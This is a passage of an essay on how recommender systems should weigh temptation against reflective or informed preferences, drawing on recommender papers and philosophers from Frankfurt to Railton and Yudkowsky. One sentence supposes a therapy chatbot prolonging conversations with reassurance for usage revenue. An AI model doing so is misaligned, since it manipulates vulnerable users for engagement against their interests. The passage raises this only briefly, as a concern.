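Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, focus more on which items people choose than on how long they stay. One of them ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

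In their model, each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user is really trying to get, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. The user also has an outside option, such as another app, a book or sleep. They choose whichever available option has the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight enrichment gets when the user chooses. Suppose it is 0.25 for someone with the following options.

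| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical epic | 10 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 10 | 8.00 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |

If the platform recommends the epic, which is the most enriching item, the user will ignore it and scroll on the other app, making the evening worth 1 to them. The science show is less enriching but tempting enough that the user will choose it over scrolling, so recommending it makes the evening worth 6. Recommending the cat videos as well would reduce the evening's value to 2, because the user would pick them. An extra recommendation can therefore harm this user, whereas someone who always chose what was best for them could ignore it.

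The platform seldom knows what else the user could be doing. Suppose that on some evenings the other app is unavailable and the only alternative has a choice score below 4, so the user would watch the epic if the platform recommended it. Recommending the science show is worth 6 every evening, while recommending the epic is worth 10 on evenings without the app and 1 on evenings with it. The epic is therefore the better recommendation if the app is available on fewer than four evenings in nine.

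Anwar and colleagues proved that this kind of calculation is enough to maximize the user's average total enrichment. In each round, the platform should recommend the item that gives the user the most enrichment on average, taking into account the chance that the user will do something else. The researchers call this strategy greedy because it doesn't plan ahead. Saving a good item for later doesn't improve the average total, even though users in the model never watch the same thing twice. Any plan that puts off the greedy choice can be rearranged to make that choice first without reducing the average total. The proof assumes that the platform knows every value in the model and the probability of each outside option. It also assumes that tastes are fixed, so watching cat videos tonight cannot make the epic less appealing tomorrow.

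In practice the platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation. Anwar and colleagues do this by combining ratings with clicks. They assume that a rating is also a weighted mixture of the two values, but that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. Suppose the weight on enrichment is 0.75 for ratings and 0.25 for choices, and the platform has worked out that the epic's score is 8 in ratings and 4 in choices. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

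0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 8

0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 4

The solution is an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 2. If people's weights were the same in both equations, the left-hand sides would be identical and the equations would not determine the two values separately.

In real data, the weights are unknown, and a click shows only that one option scored higher than the others on the screen. The method therefore searches for the values and weights that best fit everyone's ratings and clicks together. It also assumes that the choice scores of outside options follow a bell curve, and that the platform knows how enriching those options are on average, perhaps from a short survey.

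Anwar and colleagues tested the strategy in a simulation with 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each strategy chose 15 items per round for another 50 rounds. The greedy strategy gave users more enrichment than recommending by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks alone, even when it had to estimate the values. The ranking of the other strategies depended on the outside options. When these were less enriching and more tempting than the items on the platform, recommending by clicks worked better than recommending by ratings, because it kept users away from those options.

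They also used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films people were recommended or which of those they chose, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the clicks. They treated a sample of each person's ratings as a series of choices, worked out what a ratings-based system would have recommended each time, and counted films outside their sample as outside options. They assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone, estimated the remaining values, and simulated 50 more rounds. The greedy strategy again did better than recommending by ratings or by clicks.

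This result is weaker evidence than it may appear because the simulation treated the estimated values as the truth, and the theorem already guarantees that no strategy can beat the greedy one on average in a world that follows the model's rules. Nobody watched a film because the strategy recommended it, or said afterwards whether they were glad they had. The ratings are real, but the test does not show that people choose in the way the model assumes.

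### Return visits and refusals

A platform might avoid the need for ratings by looking at whether people come back. In *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), four researchers at Meta start from the idea that a session someone merely found hard to leave may bring them back soon, but that only a useful one will keep bringing them back. In their model, each session temporarily raises the rate at which the user returns. After t days, the increase is the sum of two terms of the form

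a · r · exp(−r·t)

where a is the average number of extra visits that the session directly causes and r is how quickly the effect fades. One term represents impulse and the other represents usefulness. The impulse term fades faster.

Suppose a moreish session and a useful session each cause 0.4 extra visits on average, but the effect of the moreish one fades at a rate of 2 per day and that of the useful one at 0.1 per day. Immediately afterwards, the moreish session adds 0.8 visits per day and the useful one 0.04. Three days later, the moreish session adds about 0.002 visits per day, while the useful one still adds about 0.03, or 15 times as much.

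Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough record of visits and content determines both effects. The platform can then rank items by their estimated usefulness. In tests on artificial data, this gave users much more value than maximising engagement did. The method's weakness is its assumption that impulsive returns fade quickly. A smoker may return to the same shop every day for thirty years, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model such long-term addiction. Their method could therefore count long-lasting compulsive returns as evidence that an item is useful.

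Users can also refuse to engage. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, supposes that the planning self decides whether to start something and the impulsive self decides how long it lasts. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. If the singer keeps them listening for 40 minutes at a time and calm music for 10, a platform that maximises listening time will keep recommending the singer unless the person refuses those recommendations more than three times in four. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click to show disapproval, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look.

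The same conflict can arise when a company charges for a chatbot by use. An engineer may want a quick answer when a longer conversation would earn the company more. A therapy chatbot may keep someone talking by offering reassurance, even if this delays their progress.

### Why the planning self should have authority

These models count only the planning self's values as the user's own. Kleinberg and colleagues chose this assumption, and they acknowledge that one could instead say that a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. The choice affects how much a session is calculated to be worth. In the second feed above, the user watches 5 more items than planned and loses 1 unit of value on each. If each of those items also gave them 1.5 units of pleasure that the plan left out, the average session would be worth 7.5, and the user would be worse off stopping on time.

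Shefrin and Thaler point out that an earlier preference is not automatically the right one. They imagine a man who wants fish for dinner when he shops at three o'clock but knows he will want meat by dinnertime. Those facts alone don't settle which he should buy. They compare him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good. He recognises this as a recurring error, so it makes sense for him to phone in his order in the afternoon. On this account, the planning self has authority because the person regards the impulse as a distortion.

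A system can look for this difference. A viewer who says every morning that they stayed up too late resembles the man in the restaurant. A viewer who merely prefers documentaries at three and comedies at nine is more like the man with the fish, and a system that held them to the documentary would be enforcing one passing taste over another.

Plans can also be too strict. A person may resolve on Sunday to give up television for the week, forgetting how tired they will be by Thursday. Shefrin and Thaler's planner would take this into account, because it aims to satisfy the doers, and an evening's relaxation counts towards that. They also recognise that self-control has drawbacks. Guilt spoils the pleasures it fails to prevent, and strict rules make people miss good opportunities. They suggest that such rules are why many students turn down subsidised loans at 3% interest, even though they could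 profit by putting the money in a savings account.

A real person's planning self may be less balanced than the one in the theory, and the models of feeds cannot detect this. If someone gives an entertaining evening a low rating because they think they ought to have been reading, Anwar and colleagues' method will record low enrichment. The method treats the more reflective judgement as closer to the truth, even when that judgement comes mostly from guilt.

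Anwar and colleagues reply to the charge of paternalism by saying that they impose no outside values and that their system only uncovers what users want and helps them get it. They argue that any recommender has to serve one self or the other, so serving the impulsive self is no more neutral than serving the planning self. They suggest letting people choose at the start between their system and one that maximises engagement. They predict that users would always choose theirs, because the planning self would be making the choice and their system serves its goals.

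This is a good answer to the complaint that designers are substituting their own tastes for the user's, but it gives less reason to think the planning self should win. If the app asked the same question at one in the morning, halfway through an episode, the impulsive self might answer, and the prediction would fail. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory would avoid this difficulty because it describes only one person, who is better off without the temptation. But for someone who always gives in, the theory of changing preferences fits the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from the person's choices which description is correct.

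Consent given in advance still has some weight. People who recognise a recurring error in themselves can ask for help with it, and they can later withdraw the request if the help is too strict. A system that let them do both would at least learn when a plan had been too strict.

### The late-night viewer at eleven o'clock

For the late-night viewer, the best recommendation changes during the evening because the outside option changes. At nine, the alternative may be scrolling on another app, so the popular science show is a good suggestion. At eleven, the alternative is sleep. If sleep has an enrichment of 12 and a temptation of 1, its choice score is 3.75. Every item in the table above scores higher, even the epic at 4, so any of them would keep the viewer up for something worth less than sleep.

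The system should therefore recommend nothing, or something dull enough that the person would choose to sleep instead. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) develops a similar idea for outings. Its recommender makes no suggestion when its confidence that the trip would be worth the time and money is too low. A video app could stop autoplay at eleven at night and suggest a break, which would give the planning self a chance to take over.

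*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) describes a system that learns when to interrupt people so as to maximise their long-run use of a platform. In its model, watching uses up a person's interest and a break lets it recover. If a viewer's interest had fully recovered by the next evening, such a system would probably not interrupt them at one in the morning, however tired they were at work.

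An assistant can also ask people what they intend to do. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) describes one that reminds users of their stated intention when habit is likely to take over. Such an assistant has to guess much less about what enriches users and what tempts them, but it depends on the user having an intention to state.

A system that used ratings could help the viewer who decided at eleven that the series was worth a bad morning. If they still rated the series highly the next day, its estimated enrichment would rise, perhaps above that of sleep, and the system would stop discouraging them. The viewer who keeps watching without thinking about stopping would be harder to help, unless a request for a rating prompted them to think about the evening.

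## The view that what people endorse on reflection is what counts

For Shefrin and Thaler's man in the restaurant, the afternoon plan takes priority over his evening hunger because he regards the hunger as misleading. On the third view, the same test applies to every such conflict, so a system should serve the desires a person approves of after thinking them over, even if the person turns out to approve of the desire to keep tapping "next".

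### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version of this idea in 1971, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have first-order desires, for things like cigarettes and sleep, and second-order desires, which are about their own desires. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout on the paper gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

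A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, without wanting to take it. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan notes that this distinction is often misread. A smoker who wants not to be moved by her craving may or may not want to be rid of the craving itself. Similarly, a viewer may enjoy being gripped by a series and object only to staying up for it. Hiding the series would take away something they like.

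Frankfurt's paper describes three kinds of addict. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own", as quoted in Pomona College's course notes. The willing addict is glad to want the drug. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever it took to get his craving back if the desire to abstain ever began to win. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict as the unwilling addict but has no preference about which desire wins.

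Frankfurt's paper is about free will and contains no theory of wellbeing. The claim that satisfying a desire benefits people only if they endorse that desire goes beyond the paper. Addiction is the obvious test case for that claim.

### Parfit's addictive drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined injecting someone with an addictive drug. They then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but becomes very painful if they don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit gives them an ample supply, so they never feel this pain. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and the rest of each day goes on as before. Most people would rather not become addicted, and would keep regretting it if they did.

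Suppose an addict's desire for an injection each morning has a strength of 10, and their standing wish not to be addicted has a strength of 2. A theory that adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, which Parfit calls summative, gives the addict a score of 7 × 10 − 7 × 2 = +56 a week. It implies that Parfit would have done this person a favour by getting them addicted and supplying the drug. He finds this implausible and proposes counting only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The addict's only global preference here is not to be addicted, so on this view the injections make their life worse.

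The comparison also applies to feeds. A platform that gave people a strong new urge every evening and then satisfied it would score very well on the summative count. Asking users whether they would prefer a year with that habit or a year without it could give the opposite result.

Parfit considered a repair closer to Frankfurt's idea, in which the theory ignores any desire that a person would prefer not to have. He rejected it because it implies that agony isn't bad for the person who suffers it. Someone in agony intensely wants not to be in that state, and would much prefer not to have this desire, since without it they would not be in pain. The repaired theory would therefore ignore the desire.

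Greenspan's distinction could solve this problem, because people in agony do want their desire for relief to move them, for instance to call a doctor. A theory that ignored only the desires people don't want to act on would therefore still count the pain. But it might also count an addict's desire for each morning's injection, since even an addict who hates the addiction may want to act on that desire when severe pain is an hour away. To get the answer Parfit wanted, a system would need the addict's view of the habit as a whole.

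But it is hard to say which preferences are global. In a guide to Parfit's appendix, the philosopher Chris Heathwood points out that a single morning's injection is also a part of the addict's life, and that the addict can consider that part as a whole. The desire for the injection would then be global too.

### Desires that involve real attraction

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, prefers to sort desires by how they feel. People have a behavioural desire for whatever they are disposed to try to get, but they are attracted only to things they look forward to with some enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only attraction matters for wellbeing. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. The man has no interest in hearing anything, and it is hard to see how turning on another radio does him any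 good.

On this theory, Parfit's case is incomplete, because Parfit doesn't say whether the injections appeal to the addict. If they don't, the addict is like the man with the radios and gains nothing. If the addict is really drawn to each one, Heathwood accepts that the addiction is a benefit, even if the addict wishes they didn't have it. He compares making someone addicted in this way to introducing a friend to a harmless food that they come to crave every day.

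| Which desires count | A week's injections | A week of wishing not to be addicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | +70 | −14 | +56 |
| Only preferences about life as a whole | Not counted | −14 | −14 |
| Only real attraction, and the addict feels none | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| Only real attraction, and the addict longs for each injection | +70 | −14 | +56 |

The last two rows assume that the addict feels a real aversion to being addicted. If they only judged addiction undignified, without minding it much, the −14 would become zero.

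Heathwood rejects the idea that endorsement decides what benefits people. He distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense from finding it appealing, and uses this to explain why giving up smoking feels so bad. A smoker who resists his cravings for a month does what he most wants to do in the behavioural sense, but cigarettes constantly appeal to him and not smoking doesn't. The month is bad for him and the benefits come in later years, so if he died of something unrelated at the end of it, he would have been better off smoking. A video app that held viewers to their bedtime might similarly make the last hour of the evening worse for them, and the benefit that made up for it would have to come the next day.

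Heathwood's account handles people who disapprove of harmless pleasures better than Frankfurt's does, but it is harder for a system to use because, as Heathwood admits, choices can be a poor guide to attraction. Asking a question such as "Were you looking forward to that?" might help. But a viewer could honestly say yes about all three hours and still want the app to stop them next time, and it isn't obvious that the app should ignore that request.

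### Why a feed has to ask

Brown holds that acting on the desires one endorses is part of being authentic, or true to oneself. He argues that feeds frustrate these desires by design, because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about what users would approve of. Someone who clicks on headlines about 1990s celebrities may well wish they didn't, but each click brings them more such headlines.

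Brown goes too far in saying that nobody can infer second-order desires from behaviour. Setting a timer or deleting an app at midnight is hard to explain without a second-order desire. But many people, including the viewer who drifts through the evening, never do such things, so the system has to ask them.

Brown suggests surveys, feeds that outside organisations curate, and recommenders that users can talk to. He concedes that people seldom use the controls they already have, but argues that this evidence is about buttons such as "See fewer posts like this", and that people might be more willing to talk to a recommender.

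Asking people what they want can also change their answer. Brown imagines that the unhappy lawyer only began to see that she would rather be a painter when a colleague asked whether she had always pictured herself practising law. He thinks feeds can prompt the same kind of discovery. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. A service that offered her only what she requested might never have shown her these.

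People can also draw the wrong conclusions about themselves from what a recommender shows them. In another of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman called Farah sees a lot of conservative religious content, assumes she is behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her family. The feed had actually selected the content based on her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their recommendations, because otherwise users may endorse or reject desires they don't have.

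### Written instructions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender that accepts requests in ordinary language. A request can be for tonight only, or it can be a standing rule, such as no political content after 8 p.m. The system adds one term to the usual weighted score:

score = usual score + w × match with the request

where w sets how much the request counts. Suppose a thriller has a usual score of 0.9 and a documentary 0.5, and the user has asked for "something that teaches me history". If the thriller matches the request at 0.1 and the documentary at 0.8, the documentary comes first whenever w is above 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The platform would normally choose w, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that it could let users choose. (In their experiments, they got better results by combining the two rankings of the films than by combining the scores.)

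A large language model could directly judge how well each item matches a request, but a platform with a billion items would need a billion judgements for every request. The researchers instead had language models invent varied requests and rate how well films matched them, producing 220,000 examples. They then trained a faster model to imitate the ratings. It turns each film into a list of numbers in advance, turns a new request into another list, and multiplies the two lists to estimate the match. Each request therefore needs only one computation by a language model.

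In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues tested how closely they could make one person's recommendations resemble another's. Adding written requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of the gap left by genre and decade filters. They then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight with both the filters and written requests, in varying order.

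| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Control over recommendations (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and interest were small enough to be due to chance, which suggests that people can steer a feed in words without finding it much harder or losing interest in the recommendations. But the participants were film enthusiasts in a half-hour session, and nobody checked whether they were glad of the recommendations a month later. They also used the tool mostly to describe their tastes, asking for films like *Dune* or older films they might enjoy. A written request is a stated preference, and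 someone can type "more like this" without reflecting. Written instructions let users tell the system what they endorse, but the system still needs a way to identify which instructions they endorse on reflection.

### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get more reflective answers. They drew on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that people judge their options as noble or base, deep or shallow, as well as more or less desirable. They define a value as a set of things that someone attends to when making a choice and cares about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend cares whether it is open only as a means to an end, but their concern that it be quiet enough for an intimate conversation may reflect a value.

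Their method, moral graph elicitation, has three stages:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should answer a difficult question. If someone replies with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made themselves, or about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to. It then writes up the value on a card, which the participant can edit.
2. Participants read short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and say whether the person has become wiser. A value counts as wiser if people who have learned to choose by it no longer need the old one, because it makes clear what mattered about the old value or balances it with something else.
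3. The judgements become a network, with an arrow from one value to another wherever most participants thought the second was wiser in that situation. PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages, then picks out the leading values. If A beats B, and D beats A, then the votes for A also help D.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions, about abortion, a child who won't do his homework, or the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol. The median participant took 15 minutes. The result contained 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the judgements formed only one small loop. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise,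 89% thought their value's position was fair.

On abortion, women with personal experience of the decision mentioned the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance.

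The stories may partly explain the agreement. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A fairer test would give half the participants a story in which the change runs the other way. The study also asked how a chatbot should advise strangers, not what would be good for the participant. To adapt the method for the late-night viewer, a system might ask whether someone who used to choose evenings by "what happens next?" and now chooses them by "what will I be glad to have seen?" has learned something.

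*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to companies, markets and governments. It proposes "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value instead of accepting any preference or any sentence as one. A ranking of A over B doesn't record whether the person is following a conviction, a fad or an addiction. A thick model would record the person's reasons and how they relate to each other. If a user asked for help with healthy living, an assistant with such a model might find out that they cared more about vitality and enjoying exercise than about their test results.

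Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. They also criticise attempts to repair preference theories with preferences about preferences, because these attempts rely on outside judgements about which preferences deserve respect. Thick models need such judgements too, since someone has to decide that a craving doesn't qualify as a value. Edelman and colleagues differ in saying so openly and in trying to restrict the form of values without dictating what they are.

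### Why the higher desire should win

Suppose a late-night viewer wants another episode, wishes they didn't, and wishes they could stop worrying about how much they watch. The third desire is about the second, and there could be a fourth about the third. A system that always followed the highest-order desire it had found might reverse its decision every time it asked the viewer another question.

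Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still desires, so appealing to them only adds more desires to the conflict. A desire doesn't gain authority by being second-order, and people can be as thoughtless about their second-order desires as a wanton is about cravings. Watson thought the important distinction was between what people desire and what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to hit his opponent with the racket without seeing any value in doing so. When people deliberate, they usually ask which action is most worth doing, and seldom ask which desire they want to act on.

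Frankfurt's first reply was that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing themselves decisively to a desire. He later compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it twice and is confident that another check would give the same answer can reasonably stop, although they could always check again. Frankfurt's (2005) lectures gave a central role to reason and love, which he thought both motivate people and limit what they can bring themselves to do. T. M. Scanlon still finds it hard to grasp what makes a desire truly a person's own on Frankfurt's account.

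The reply about the sum is enough for many practical purposes. A system can ask the same question on several days and in different moods, and stop when the answer stops changing. Given Watson's objection, "Which of these evenings was more worth having?" is a better question than "Do you wish you wanted this less?", and it is closer to what Klingefjord and colleagues asked. But people's values don't fully determine what they embrace either. Watson later conceded that people sometimes embrace a course of action wholeheartedly without judging it best, because it is thrilling or fun. The viewer who decides that a series is worth a bad morning may be one of them.

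### Shame, upbringing and answers that look good

People can endorse the wrong things. Heathwood imagines someone whose severe religious upbringing left them with a preference against innocent pleasures that they regularly enjoy. He thinks it would be best for them to lose this preference and second best to enjoy the pleasures anyway. A system that served only endorsed desires would help them give the pleasures up. Similarly, a woman who grew up believing that ambition is selfish may sincerely disown her wish for a career, and a feed designed to serve only the desires she endorses would stop showing her job advertisements. Frankfurt held that it makes no difference how people came to identify with a desire, so his account gives no grounds for objecting to either outcome.

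Defenders can add conditions. The interviews for the moral graph check whether a value matters for its own sake, which might exclude giving up television only to avoid a parent's disapproval. This wouldn't help if the person had come to disapprove of television themselves. A system could also ask whether people still approve of a desire after considering where it came from, but that moves towards asking what a better-informed version of them would want.

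Other answers are insincere. Edelman and colleagues warn that social pressure and the wish to signal loyalty to a group affect how people describe their values. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that asking about real choices makes it harder to pretend, because it takes practice to know what living by a value involves. They found that people who began with slogans were just as likely as others to say that their final values expressed what they cared about. This shows that participants were content with the result, but they could have been content without being candid.

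Instructions that users give their own feeds have an advantage over surveys because users have to live with the results. Someone can claim to love opera in a survey without consequence, but if they ask an app for opera, they have to sit through it or change the request. If the setting is private, they also have no one else to impress, though they may still want to impress themselves. Requests that a user makes and then repeatedly undoes are therefore worth asking the user about, since they may come from weakness of will or from an ideal the user never really held.

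### The late-night viewer and the willing addict

The system would first ask the late-night viewer about the habit as a whole, at a calm moment and more than once. A viewer who tries to stop and hates failing could set a standing rule, such as no new episodes after eleven. The same rule would suit someone who seldom stays up but regrets it when they do. A viewer who decides at eleven that tonight's series is worth staying up for could lift the rule, and the system might ask the next day whether they still agreed with the decision. The drifting viewer, who has no opinion until someone asks, benefits most from this approach.

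If a person gives conflicting answers at breakfast and at one in the morning, the system can show them each answer at the other time of day. Someone who reads their morning answer at night and accepts it has endorsed it. If they reject it every night and reaffirm it every morning, they may have no settled endorsement, and the system would be guessing if it chose either answer.

On this view, if a viewer is a willing addict, glad to be hooked and still glad after thinking it over, the system should keep recommending episodes even if the lost sleep is damaging their health. Frankfurt's description suggests a way to check whether a viewer is a willing addict. With the viewer's agreement, the app could turn off automatic play and late recommendations for a few weeks, until the urge had faded, and then ask whether to restore them. A willing addict would say yes, while someone who had only been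 making the best of a habit they couldn't break might be relieved to leave them off.

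## The view that the target is what a better-informed self would want

The fourth view is that a system should serve informed preferences, which are what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. A viewer who is glad to be hooked may not know what the habit is doing to them. They might believe five hours' sleep suits them and blame their bad mornings on work. Thinking harder about their desires would not correct that belief.

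### Why theorists moved beyond actual desires

On the simplest desire theory, something is good for a person if they want it. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) traces how philosophers amended this theory. Somebody may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so philosophers required full information. Information is useless to someone who can't take it in, so philosophers also assumed greater powers of understanding. A person who has read about two films may still not know how each would affect them, so experience of the options was added. Finally, the person has to reason well from all of this.

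People's idealised desires also include things they don't yet want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple but would love it. They don't want it now, but eating it would benefit them.

In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational. The person who has the desire repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, and the desire is rational if it survives. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, although it uses only facts and logic, and nobody tells the person what to value.

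### Railton's adviser

A fully informed self may have different needs from the actual person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay, describes someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up when it starts. Their informed self already knows the time, so doesn't want to look it up. A smoker's informed self might have lost all interest in cigarettes and so have no use for nicotine patches, even though the actual smoker could need them.

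Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, solved this problem by making the informed self an adviser. He imagines a version of an actual person, A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no mistakes in working out how to achieve a goal. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position. A+ can therefore want A to look up the film times, or to try the patches.

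Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and the milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows this and how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids. Taking everything into account, Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want them.

Even without advice, Lonnie might learn to want what is good for him. In Railton's story he drinks the milk, feels worse, happens to buy some 7-Up and feels much better the next morning. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Railton thinks that trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their interests. A learning system could use this by giving extra weight to what experienced users settle on. But Railton warns that a person can go through life without noticing some of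 their most basic interests. Trial and error works particularly badly for addiction, because a cigarette brings relief within seconds and does most of its harm decades later.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to machines. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B would not really help him by handing over box A. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his volition. He proposed that an extremely powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured together for longer. The AI should act only where those wishes agree.

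Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong when extrapolating one person's volition. Spread is unpredictability, as when the person might end up wanting either of two things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. All three should make the AI more cautious, especially about taking positive action. It should consider a distant future self's warning that people will regret something, but not an incomprehensible instruction to fill their lives with cheesecake.

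Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, reserves the proposal for extremely advanced systems and advises against trying it on the first such system. It lists three improvements for an individual: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having more self-knowledge, with some increase in self-control.

| | Brandt | Railton | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
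| Facts | Relevant facts that are available | Everything about the person and their circumstances | Whatever the AI knows |
| Reasoning | Free of logical errors | Perfect at finding means to ends | Faster and better, with more arguments considered |
| Experience | Vivid reminders of the facts | Vivid knowledge of what each option involves | Growing up further, in contact with other people |
| Time to reflect | Enough for repeated reminders | No set period | Possibly years |
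| What counts | The desires that survive | What the adviser wants the actual person to want | Predictable wishes, which for humanity must also agree |

### Whether the craving would survive

Brandt's test makes whether a craving is rational depend on the person's psychology. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes him as saying that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it. If a smoker pictured a cancer ward every morning for a year and craved cigarettes as much as ever, the craving would count as rational. It would get its full weight, but smoking still might not be the best choice, because the desire to stay healthy might also survive and be stronger.

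The test works better on people who haven't started smoking. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, considers a 20-year-old who knows they will be terrified of lung cancer at 60 but finds 60 too far away to worry about. Vivid facts might remove their desire to take up smoking. The same facts are less likely to remove an established craving set off by the smell of smoke, because that craving doesn't rest on a false belief.

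For Railton, the adviser can know that the craving will persist and still want the smoker not to act on it. The adviser also takes the craving into account, because it affects how painful stopping would be, so a smoker of 40 and a smoker of 95 might get different advice. Railton accepts that some people could have a real interest in things that others find repellent, so he can't rule out an adviser who tells a willing addict to carry on.

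Yudkowsky's version can discount a craving that the person wishes they didn't have, an idea close to Frankfurt's second-order desires. In his example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so Yudkowsky excludes the killing from Fred's volition. In a comment on the essay about ideal advisers, Yudkowsky says that if a system predicts he would think heroin a great idea once addicted, he doesn't want it to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He wants his current values to judge the future craving. This protects people who are not yet addicted, but a willing addict's current values already include taking the drug. Imagining the person with more self-control doesn't settle the matter either, since, as Arbital acknowledges, someone has to say which parts of a person should control which others.

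### One adviser and many lives

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no one could serve as the adviser this view requires. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life requires being a different sort of person. Someone who could become either sort at will would have no settled personality, and so no standpoint from which to prefer one life to the other.

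Sobel made a similar argument in 1994, using first kisses. An adviser who had already experienced several could not experience another one as a first kiss. To get around this, the adviser might live each possible life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out four objections that Sobel raised:

1. The adviser's outlook changes over time, so there are many advisers, who may disagree.
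2. Suddenly remembering a life may be nothing like living it.
3. The process might drive the adviser mad.
4. An adviser who had known near-perfection might consider the actual person better off dead, as someone might judge their own life after a severe brain injury.

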